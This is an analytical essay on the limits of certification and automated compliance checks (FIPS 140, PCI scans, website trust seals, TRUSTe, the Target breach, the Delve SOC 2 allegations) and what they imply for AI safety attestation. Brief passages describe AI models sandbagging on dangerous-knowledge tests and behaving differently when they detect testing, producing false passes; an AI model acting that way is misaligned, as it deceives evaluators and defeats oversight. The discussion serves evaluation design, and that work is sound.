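Fixing a flaw in a module creates a new version, which has no validation. In 2007 this caused trouble for OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library that many other products build on. Metzger (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, passed on a notice from Steve Marquess, who handled the library's validation. Marquess wrote that the developers could not patch a newly reported vulnerability in the usual way. The reviewers also wanted a fix for a second, harmless bug in a self-test that FIPS 140 requires. Changes to that code took considerably longer to approve, so the harmless bug delayed the vulnerability fix. Meanwhile the programme had in effect revoked the existing validation. Marquess hoped for approval in as little as a couple of weeks, but a full validation took about a year on average.

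NIST acknowledges on its page about automating the programme that federal users "face a dilemma", because they are advised to patch promptly but a patch can invalidate the configuration that passed.

Long queues made the dilemma worse. In September 2020 NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page reported a "significant backlog". *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy in this field, says the government's part of a validation under the current version of the standard took 647 days one October and 728 days the following May, probably in 2023 and 2024. The programme responded with interim certificates that last two years instead of five. *The NCCoE's Automation of CMVP*, by the testing laboratory atsec, says these offer less assurance because the reviews behind them were less rigorous.

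The queue has since shortened, from 244 modules on 24 July 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST's *Modules In Process List*). Of the 13 modules listed as waiting for a review to begin, nine had received that status within the previous five weeks. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had held it since 2025, possibly because a review starts only after the laboratory pays a fee.

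But reviews themselves still take months, and a user with a vulnerable module needs the patch much sooner. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module had been on the Modules in Process list for at least 341 days by May 2026, including 250 before its review began. Archer's (2026) *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* announced that SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May. The reviewers and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it at the end of November.

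The largest change in the rules came from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP's *Focusing on Delivery* (2025) announced a policy that puts fixing known vulnerabilities first because, in FedRAMP's words, they "can create risks that outweigh the assurance value provided through validation". Cloud providers may now follow an "update stream", the latest patched versions of a module that has already passed validation. They must show that each major new version goes to the validation programme within six months of release, according to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 Compliance*. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes a widely used module, began offering such a stream that August.

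FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), in force since June, keeps this option. Even providers with "Class D" certifications, who must otherwise use validated modules, may use those modules' update streams. A note added in October excludes new algorithms that have never passed validation.

This trade is sensible, but until the next review, the vendor may be the only party that has judged the patched code. The policy also applies only to cloud services, so other federal buyers still face the old choice.

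### USB drives that opened without the password

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS reported that it could read the files on several encrypted USB drives without the password. At least three of the models, made by SanDisk and Verbatim, had FIPS 140-2 certificates, according to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010).

The drives encrypted files with AES, a standard cipher that remains secure. To unlock a drive, the user typed a password into a program on the computer. If the password was correct, the program sent the drive a string of characters. SySS found that the string was the same for every password and every drive of this type. It wrote a small tool that made the program send the string even after a wrong password.

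In its initial analysis, NIST attributed the flaw to the software on the computer, not to the module it had certified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reported that Verbatim made the same distinction. NIST had not revoked any of the certificates when Nextgov's article appeared. Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, while Kingston, whose drives had the same flaw, recalled several models.

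The distinction may be formally correct, but it understates the hardware's failure. The drive released its contents to anyone who sent a fixed string, so the strength of its encryption hardly mattered. In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, Schneier (2010) blamed a common misreading of the certificate. He wrote that Level 2 certification means only that a device uses certain good algorithms and has some protection against tampering, but that marketing departments encourage customers to equate this with security.

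### Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakness in the standard itself

A computer makes encryption keys with a random number generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. In June 2006 NIST approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history and explains how its back door works.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of adding points on such a curve, and so of multiplying a point by a whole number. The generator holds a secret number s and computes two things from it:

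output = x-coordinate of sQ, minus 16 bits

next secret number = x-coordinate of sP

Working backwards from sQ to s is infeasible. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output, tries at most 65,536 values for the missing bits, and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next secret number. From there the attacker can compute every later output, including those that become encryption keys.

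Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this attack in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. The standard let users generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but a module that did so could not get a FIPS validation. In December 2013 Marquess said that OpenSSL had asked its laboratory whether it had any choice, and learned that it had to use the suspect points.

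Dozens of commercial libraries offered the generator. Most vendors left it off by default, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, listed only one company, RSA, as having it on. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents that appeared to confirm the back door. NIST immediately advised against using the generator and removed it from its draft guidance the following April (NIST, 2014).

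Bernstein and others also measured how practical the attack was. They replaced the points in several libraries with points for which they knew d, then attacked the encrypted connections that websites use. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack took less than three seconds against one RSA library, about an hour against another, and between one and three hours against Microsoft's. CERT/CC knew of no attack on a real product, but a successful eavesdropper would have left little trace.

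Testing modules against the standard could not have exposed this weakness, because a module that followed the standard perfectly was a vulnerable one.

OpenSSL's version of the generator had a different defect, which the tests should have caught. It passed the algorithm tests several hundred times, on many platforms, yet it failed whenever anyone used it normally. The bug was in code for a self-test that FIPS 140 requires, and it had no effect in the special mode that the algorithm tests needed. A one-line patch would have fixed it, but would also have voided the validation. Because NIST had disowned the generator, OpenSSL left the bug in place and set about removing the code. Marquess inferred from the bug that nobody had been using OpenSSL's version.

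### How the automated tests work

Marquess's conclusion that validation testing "isn't very useful" for catching real-world problems is too harsh on the algorithm tests. According to an archived NIST page, 27% of the algorithms submitted for voluntary testing had security flaws, which the vendors corrected during testing. The figure is NIST's assessment of its own programme and does not show how serious the flaws were. Still, GAO could not get a comparable figure from the US Common Criteria scheme, which kept no such count.

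NIST has since automated these tests with its Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes the process. The laboratory's software first sends NIST's server a list of the algorithms the module supports and their options, such as the message lengths accepted by a hash function, which turns a message into a short fingerprint. The server generates matching test inputs. The laboratory runs them through the module and returns the outputs, and the server checks them and sends back the results. If everything passes, the laboratory can request a certificate that links the results to the module and the platform it ran on.

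*Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)* (Celi, 2021) reports that most validations take a few minutes from start to finish. The system also handles large volumes. Geomys, which maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic module, says that one certificate for the module has 3,366 rows because the module has many algorithms and runs on many platforms.

Geomys still could not submit the module for full validation, because it was waiting for a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness. Faster algorithm tests have not removed the slower steps that follow them. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2025) describe module validation as "heavily manual" and out of step with the speed of the industry. Their project has built software that instantly checks a laboratory's submission for inconsistencies,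 but they found that people still have to examine some kinds of evidence. They propose letting accredited companies test their own products and report directly to NIST. This would bring back a conflict of interest, although NIST would still set the algorithm tests and check the results.

The algorithm tests work because every input has exactly one correct output. The hash function SHA-256, for example, must turn the message "abc" into a value that begins with ba7816bf. Nobody has to choose a threshold or judge whether an answer is good enough. The vendor doesn't choose the inputs, so it cannot select the ones its module handles well. NIST never receives the module, so the vendor could cheat by computing the answers with somebody else's software. The main safeguard against that is an honest laboratory.

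### What correct answers cannot show

A finite set of inputs can miss a rare error. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is about one in 23,000. If it affects one input in a million, the chance is 99.9%. NIST improves these odds by choosing inputs likely to trigger errors, but only errors of kinds it has anticipated.

Other flaws never show up in the output. The chip affected by TPM-Fail produced valid signatures but leaked its secrets through the time it took to sign. Similarly, a tester gives a random number generator a known starting value and checks the numbers that follow, so the test can't detect whether the starting values in real use are easy to guess. NIST therefore validates sources of randomness separately.

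### Which AI safety properties have this form

Some questions about AI systems do have a single correct answer that an outsider can check. A cryptographic fingerprint shows whether the model a company is running is the same file the company tested. A tester can attempt a forbidden action and see whether an AI agent's permission system blocks it. These questions are mostly about the software around a model, and automated reports on them could be as reliable as NIST's.

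A tester can sometimes rewrite a vaguer requirement in this form. ACME's detector had to estimate which strings in its logs were personal data. An outside body could instead plant invented names and phone numbers in customer tickets each week and search the logs for exactly those strings. The search would find every verbatim copy, with almost no false alarms, and ACME could not choose easy cases. The search would still miss a leak in which the assistant paraphrased the data or split up a phone number.

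An automated test of dangerous knowledge is much better evidence that a model has the knowledge than that it lacks it. A question about virology can have one right answer, as a cryptographic test does, but the safe result here is a low score. A cryptographic module can hardly get thousands of answers right by accident, whereas a model can get them wrong because the tester prompted it badly or because it was holding back.

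Most of what people want to know about a model's behaviour can't be checked against a single correct answer. There is no one correct reply to a person in distress, and whether to refuse a question can depend on who asks it. Somebody has to write a standard for good answers, and a person or another model has to apply it. Honesty is even harder to test, because a tester would need to know what the model believes as well as what is true. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, much as OpenSSL's generator worked only in test mode.

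## Payment card scans and website trust seals: frequent automated checks that sellers paid for

Online shops that accept payment cards must generally pass an automated security scan every three months. The scanning software then produces an Attestation of Scan Compliance, which shows a pass only if every scanned computer passed, according to Qualys' *PCI Report*. These scans are the closest precedent for continuous automated attestation. An outside company runs them, which is a safeguard that ETSI's self-assessment path lacks, but the shop chooses and pays that company.

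### How the scans work

Visa, Mastercard and other card brands created the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which maintains a security standard, PCI DSS, for everyone who handles card data. Shops must show their banks that they comply. At least once every three months, a shop needs a passing scan of its internet-facing systems from an approved scanning vendor (PCI SSC, *ASV Resource Guide*, 2024). The council tests each vendor's scanner before approving the vendor and repeats the approval every year (PCI SSC, *Approved Scanning Vendors*). The latest version of the standard extends the scans to more small online shops because criminals were attacking them at an alarming rate, according to PCI SSC's *Resource Guide*.

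A scan can check only what is visible from outside, so shops also assess themselves with a questionnaire. On-site audits are mostly for companies with more than a million card transactions a year. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, went through the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire and found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31. For the rest, a small shop's bank mostly has to trust the shop's answers. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card brand may fine a shop if a breach reveals them.

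### A test shop with 35 flaws

To test the scans, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, using software that real shops use. Scanners could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, but not the other six, because those concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers. The rules required a shop to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it could pass.

The researchers ordered scans like any other customer. After each scan they fixed only what the vendor demanded, then had the shop scanned again until it passed. They tested six services, four of them on the council's approved list. They withheld the services' names because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results.

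| Scanner | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

The last column includes up to three flaws that the rules allowed the shop to keep. Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because Scanner 4 uses Scanner 1's technology, so a shop could pay $2,500 more a year for the same scan.

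All six services passed the shop while it was sending customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None of them detected either of two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. The scanners tested the shop heavily, sending it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better on the flaws the card scanners missed, and only one of them found one of the SQL injections. Part of the problem is that such flaws are hard to find automatically from outside.

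That doesn't explain why vendors passed the shop despite flaws that their scanners *had* detected. All six scanners detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet. The council's guidelines require automatic failure for this, but four of the services listed it as minor and passed the shop. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that five of the six services broke the guidelines by letting detected flaws through. Two of those five were not on the approved list, and two shared a scanner, so the fairest count is that vendors broke the guidelines with two of the three separate approved scanners. The sample is small, but it covers vendors that had passed the council's own tests.

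Like Common Criteria laboratories, scanning vendors have a commercial reason to be lenient. Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, reported complaints that some merchants just wanted the cheapest and easiest pass. Jeremiah Grossman, whose company WhiteHat Security was an approved vendor, told eWEEK that some customers argued about the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. WhiteHat sent them to another vendor it thought would pass them.

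After seeing the results, a member of the council told the researchers that the council constantly changes its test sites so that vendors cannot learn the answers. It also warns or removes vendors after feedback from their customers. Changing the test sites is a sensible precaution, but a vendor could still be strict in the council's tests and lenient with paying customers. Customer feedback is a weak safeguard because a shop that passes with serious flaws has little reason to complain.

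### The survey of live shops

Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real websites that take card payments. To avoid disrupting the sites, they ran only 17 of their tests and sent very few requests. Even so, they found that 1,031 sites, or 86%, had at least one flaw that should have prevented a pass.

The researchers didn't know which sites had passed a scan, and assumed that most had because banks require it. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 760 sites, was failing to check that scripts loaded from other websites had not been altered. Criminals use altered scripts to steal card details, but they must first get control of a script. Only one of the six scanners tested for this weakness. However, 520 sites (43%) had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least that many had a problem other than the missing script check. The other flaws included sending sensitive data unencrypted (169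 sites) and running remote-access software with known vulnerabilities (112 sites).

### Security seals and the sites that display them

Some website owners also pay for a security seal, a small image from a company such as McAfee showing visitors that the site has passed a security scan. The provider typically repeats the scan every day or week, which is the frequency that advocates of continuous attestation have in mind. *Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten providers, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year, and found 8,302 websites that used their seals.

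They matched 2,238 of these sites with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, a comparison the Common Criteria study could not make. The researchers looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice that a visitor's browser can detect. Six showed no significant difference. Sites with seals were more likely to protect their login cookies from theft by malicious scripts (42% vs. 30%), but less likely to protect forms against forged requests (6% vs. 12%) or to prevent other sites from embedding their pages in a deceptive frame (4% vs. 5%). These signs suggest how careful a site's administrator is, not how many flaws the site has, but they give a shopper no reason to prefer a site with a seal.

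Van Goethem and colleagues also built an online shop with 12 security flaws and obtained seals for it from eight of the providers. The best scanner found 5 of the 11 flaws it was supposed to look for, and two scanners found none. The researchers observed that these two checked mainly for open network ports and certain files, which does not reveal flaws in a shop's own pages.

Human testers did far better. The researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. With eight hours for each site, they found severe flaws in seven of the nine. At three of the four shops among them, they could order goods or services at prices they chose. Nine volunteers are not a representative sample, but each had a seal at the time. At one certified shop, the message asking for permission caused a database error because it contained an apostrophe, in a word like "don't", which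 is a classic symptom of an SQL injection vulnerability.

A dishonest site owner could also cheat easily. The scans always came from the same known internet addresses, so the researchers added two lines to their server's configuration that sent the scanner to a harmless static page, while ordinary visitors still saw the vulnerable shop. This worked against every provider. Occasional scans from unfamiliar addresses would make this trick harder. An AI model that recognises a test could produce the same kind of false pass without its developer's knowledge.

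### What a missing seal tells an attacker

When a site fails its scan, most providers give the owner a few days to fix the problem and then make the seal invisible. No provider displays a failing seal, so an ordinary visitor cannot tell a site that has failed from one that never bought a seal.

An attacker can tell when a site has failed its scan, because the code that loads the seal stays on the page while the provider replaces the usual logo with a transparent or one-pixel image. Van Goethem and colleagues visited 8,302 sites every day for two months and saw the seal appear or disappear on 333 of them. Another 189 sites had a blank seal throughout, though some of those may have stopped paying. After finding a site that failed, the attacker can buy a seal for their own website, record the scanner's requests, and repeat them against the failed site, which may reveal the exact flaw.

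Keeping the seal visible after a failure avoids this problem but makes the seal meaningless. Norton, which had the most clients of any provider in the study, kept its seal visible. The researchers saw no technical solution and advised site owners to fix flaws before the grace period ends. An AI developer would face a similar problem if its public report changed to "fail" as soon as a test found a way around the model's safeguards. A short, fixed delay for repairs would be reasonable if the developer publishes the failure afterwards.

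### TRUSTe: a seal that was evidence against a site

TRUSTe's seal certified how a website handled personal data, not how well it resisted attack. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

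| Sites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor's data marked as untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

This result could arise from which sites applied for seals, even if the seal made no site worse. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a dubious site can gain a lot. If both can get one easily, dubious sites will apply more often. This is adverse selection, the mechanism behind Akerlof's market for lemons. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers had little reason to prevent it, since they earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. TRUSTe revoked only two certificates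 in its first ten years.

Edelman also explained why a worthless seal can survive. Reputable companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal, and visitors who had learned to trust it there would go on trusting it elsewhere for some time. The membership did get worse. None of the 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. (These figures judge the early members by their later behaviour, because SiteAdvisor had no older data.)

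TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that all the others had to change their website, policies or practices first. That may be true, but a site can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. This objection is stronger, because a site could send its members hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules, so Edelman was partly measuring something the seal had never covered. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and TRUSTe conceded that it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

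The association could also arise because TRUSTe's members ran complex sites, which have more ways to fail an automated check. When Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association became weaker but remained statistically significant.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine's, did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites that carried it, about 1%, were untrustworthy, although a difference based on so few sites could be due to chance. To qualify, a company had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, whose staff could examine it, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. The stricter process was slow, though. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

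### The annual checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process, in a settlement that the FTC (2015) made final the following March.

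The payment comes to less than $200 per missed check, while TRUSTe charged its largest clients up to $7,999 a year. The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation, yet TRUSTe had been skipping these checks for years before the FTC acted.

Automation would help with this failure. Software can run checks on schedule at almost no cost and record each date and result. If outsiders could see that record, a missing check would be obvious within days. Without dated evidence, a seal looks the same whether or not anyone has rechecked the site.

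### Target: certified in September, breached in November

The US retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. In mid-November, attackers entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). By the end of the month, they had infected most of Target's cash registers with software that copied card details as customers paid. They stole about 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

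Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, described a growing list of retailers and payment processors that, like Target, said they had passed their annual inspection less than a year before reporting a breach.

The dates support ETSI's case against the annual audit to some extent, but Target already had continuous monitoring. Its security software raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed the program that would send the stolen data out of the network. The data began to leave on 2 December. Target's security team didn't act on the alerts, and the company learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. Monitoring gave Target about two days to prevent the theft, which an annual audit could not have done, but it could only help if someone acted on the alerts.

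### "Not compliant at the time"

When a certified company suffers a breach, the card industry usually replies that the company was not compliant at the time. On this view, the standard works and the company must have let its security slip after the assessment. eWEEK's *Preventing Target's Troubles* defended the standard similarly, noting that Target had been compliant "at one point in time" and blaming the breach on a failure of process.

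The ignored alerts fit this explanation well, since an assessor in September could not have known how staff would respond in November. Target's network layout fits it less well. Days after the breach became public, Target hired security experts from Verizon to look for weaknesses. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained their confidential report, nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. A large company rarely rebuilds its network in two months, so this weakness probably existed when Target passed its assessment. If so, either the assessor missed it or the standard allowed it, and Target's compliance had not lapsed in either case.

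There is also a problem with how investigators reach the verdict. PCI DSS has 79 detailed items under its 12 main requirements. Suppose a company has a 99% chance of meeting each item on a given day, and the items are independent. The chance that it meets all 79 is then

0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 45%

More than half of such careful companies would be non-compliant on any given day. The survey of live shops also found disqualifying flaws on 86% of the sites. An investigator who searches a breached company for a violation will therefore nearly always find one, but would probably also have found one at a company that had not been breached. The violation may also have been unrelated to the attack.

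If any breach counts as proof that compliance had already lapsed, no breach can ever count against the certificate. When the industry defends the standard this way, it gives up most of what other people were supposed to learn from the certificate. A customer who paid by card at Target in late November could rely only on the September result. If compliance could have lapsed unnoticed at any moment since then, the customer could learn very little from that result about whether the card was safe.

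The reply could still be correct, and it could be tested fairly. Assessors would examine certified companies, some breached and some not, using evidence from before the breaches and without knowing which companies had been breached. If the breached companies failed much more often, that would show that compliance offers real protection, and the industry would have good reason to check it more frequently.

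## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations: software that writes the evidence

Large American companies commonly ask software suppliers for a security report, called a SOC 2 report, before trusting them with their data. In March, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying SOC 2 reports that described tests nobody had carried out. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former customer who worked with other customers. Delve denies the accusation. The alleged conduct is worse than that of the scanning vendors, who missed many flaws in online shops but did scan them.

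### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on how well a supplier, such as a cloud provider or payroll processor, protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, sets the standards. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that a SOC 2 report is an attestation, not a certification. An examination can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies that both "have SOC 2" may have been examined on quite different things.

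The company also chooses its own controls, which are measures (such as encrypting every laptop) against particular risks. The accountant judges whether the controls suit the risks and tests whether the company carries them out.

| Part of the report | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Opinion on the description and the controls | Accountant |
| Management's assertion | Signed statement that the company's claims are accurate | Company |
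| System description | The product, the systems behind it and the security measures | Company |
| Controls and tests | List of controls, with a test and a result for each | Company lists the controls; accountant writes the tests and results |

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually six to twelve months.

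Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur who was once personally responsible for a company's compliance with US health-privacy law, gives an example of such a test in *Delve into compliance theatre*. An auditor asks how many employees left during the period, and the company answers 117. The auditor then picks nine of them and asks whether and when the company got each laptop back. The company cannot know in advance which nine the auditor will pick, so it has to keep track of all 117.

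Start-ups usually first hear of SOC 2 when they try to sell to a larger company. That company's own controls may require all its suppliers to have SOC 2 reports, so the suppliers ask their own suppliers for them too. According to McKenzie, even a $15,000 trial with another start-up can depend on having a report.

### What compliance software does when it works

Companies used to prepare for these examinations by collecting screenshots of their settings, often once a year. Compliance software instead connects to a company's cloud accounts and its identity system, which controls who can log in. It reads the settings and compares them with the controls at least daily. If someone makes a private storage folder public, the software alerts the company and records the date. The accountant can use these records as evidence, and the company can show customers a summary on a public "trust page". This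 is much the same cycle as ETSI's, applied to ordinary computer security.

Collecting evidence with software is an improvement on screenshots. A screenshot shows one device at one moment, and the employee can change the setting back a minute later. Software can also check every item instead of a sample. Suppose the company in McKenzie's example had failed to recover five of the 117 laptops. A random sample of nine would miss all five about two times in three. A program that compares the list of departed employees with the equipment records would find all five, if the records are right.

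*Understanding Various SOC 2 Tools* (2021), a buyers' guide from the accounting firm Moss Adams, raises the question of whether the data that the software collects is accurate. It also advises checking whether a product offers "canned" controls or ones tailored to the company's risks. Pawlicki welcomes software that organises evidence or helps accountants work faster, but objects to vendors that try to automate the whole examination.

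### What the leaked documents show

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve advertised that it would find the customer's auditor and deliver an "exception-free" report, meaning the auditor found no failures.

In December 2025, an anonymous email warned hundreds of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports, but called the email's other claims false and assured customers that their reports were valid. DeepDelver's article mostly analyzes those drafts.

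DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, or 99.8%. McKenzie and others misreported this as the reports being 99.8% identical, but the figure is the share of reports that contain the sentence, not the share of text they have in common. Shared wording is also weak evidence of fraud. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that compliance platforms commonly use standard sets of controls, so overlap is expected, and that auditors supplied Delve's templates.

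That is a fair answer for a list of controls but a poor one for test results. All 259 Type II drafts stated that the company had no security incidents, made no significant changes to key staff and lost no customers during the period. Even if each company independently had only a 5% chance of a significant staff change, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about one in 590,000. For the cyber insurance control, every draft reported that no incident had occurred, which doesn't show whether the company was insured.

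Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had supplied a description of its business. Someone had also entered "g" as a company name, apparently to test the system, and the resulting draft included an independent auditor's report on "g".

Delve's main defence is that these were only drafts. It says licensed auditors then tested the controls independently and issued the final reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a later statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026). But that doesn't contradict DeepDelver's allegation, which is that Delve wrote the reports and others signed them.

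DeepDelver compared draft and final reports for several customers, including Ziina and Cluely, and found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed. This is the most damaging finding, although the article gives only a few examples. Unchanged text doesn't prove that nobody did any tests, since an accountant could test everything and find that the draft was right. That is believable for one company, but hardly for hundreds whose drafts all described the same uneventful three months.

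In April Delve also attacked the source, saying that a malicious attacker had bought its product under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. McKenzie thinks DeepDelver may well have links to a competitor, and McKenzie's podcast has carried advertisements for Vanta, a possible competitor. These are good reasons to check the claims carefully, but they don't make the documents false. Delve's complaint that the attacker took its "audit tracking spreadsheet" is evidence that the spreadsheet is genuine.

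### Board minutes, integrations and trust pages

Delve's software offered customers pre-filled forms, including ten standard risks, responses to three imaginary security incidents and the minutes of a board meeting. DeepDelver published the default minutes, which have blanks for the action items and the date of the next meeting. DeepDelver also admits that the author's company adopted these minutes for a meeting that never took place.

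Delve replied that these were templates, and that customers were responsible for editing and completing them. That is partly right, since a template becomes false evidence only when somebody submits it as a record of something that didn't happen. But auditors use minutes to confirm that the board met, and if it didn't, the customer can't make the minutes true by completing the template.

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve itself marked security training, background checks and device checks as complete for employees who had done none of them. If true, this would be much worse than handing out templates. Delve's *Response* denies in general terms that the company produced fake evidence, but doesn't mention this claim.

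The two sides also disagree about how much of the evidence Delve collected automatically. DeepDelver examined the data the platform sent to a user's browser and counted 14 integrations that logged in to an outside service, while the other hundred or more were forms for uploading screenshots. Delve says it supports "120+ automated integrations and subservices". It may be counting several services from one cloud provider separately, but its reply doesn't list them.

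The trust pages had a similar problem. DeepDelver compared 322 public pages of customers whose only listed framework was SOC 2, and 321 of them showed the same 51 controls. A standard set of controls would explain this without any dishonesty. The more serious allegation is that a new customer could publish the page, with every control marked as complete, before doing any work. DeepDelver's company used such a page to help close deals. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by experts), but the company had only run an automated scan. According to DeepDelver, Delve redesigned the pages in January 2026 and stopped claiming to monitor the controls live, but a customer who had completed nothing could still show green ticks for every control.

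### One party on both sides of the audit

SOC 2 requires that whoever produces the evidence be separate from whoever judges it. Software can safely produce much of the evidence if an independent accountant judges it. DeepDelver alleges that Delve both produced and judged the evidence, and that the accountants did little more than sign the reports.

According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, which operated from India using American mailing addresses. Delve had told customers that its auditors were based in the United States, so their location bears on Delve's honesty, but whether they were licensed and did the tests matters more to anyone relying on a report. Delve describes its auditors as independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use, and says customers may bring their own. Accorp has denied any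 affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog. The leaked drafts contain text written in advance but don't show what the auditors examined before signing, so the claim that they checked nothing is an inference, though a strong one.

A software vendor can weaken the separation without forging anything. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns accountants about vendors that send them a large share of their clients, sell the software and the examination as one package, or set fixed deadlines. It also cites promising a "clean audit" as an example of advertising that the profession's code may prohibit, and Delve's offer of an "exception-free" report looks very similar. Under Common Criteria, vendors pay the laboratories that judge them, but here the accountant may also depend on the software company for a steady supply of clients.

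The profession knew about this risk. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an AICPA alert about audits that rely on information from a vendor's own tool, and about apparently unlicensed auditors appearing on vendors' websites. In February 2026, weeks before DeepDelver's article, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* warned that large numbers of poor reports could damage confidence in all SOC reports.

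If the allegations are true, an openly labelled self-assessment would have misled customers less than the SOC 2 reports did, because customers take the accountant's name on a report to mean that someone outside the company has checked its claims.

### The response so far

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory in early April. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Delve also faced a separate accusation that it had resold another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own, so the decision can't be read as a verdict on the audits.

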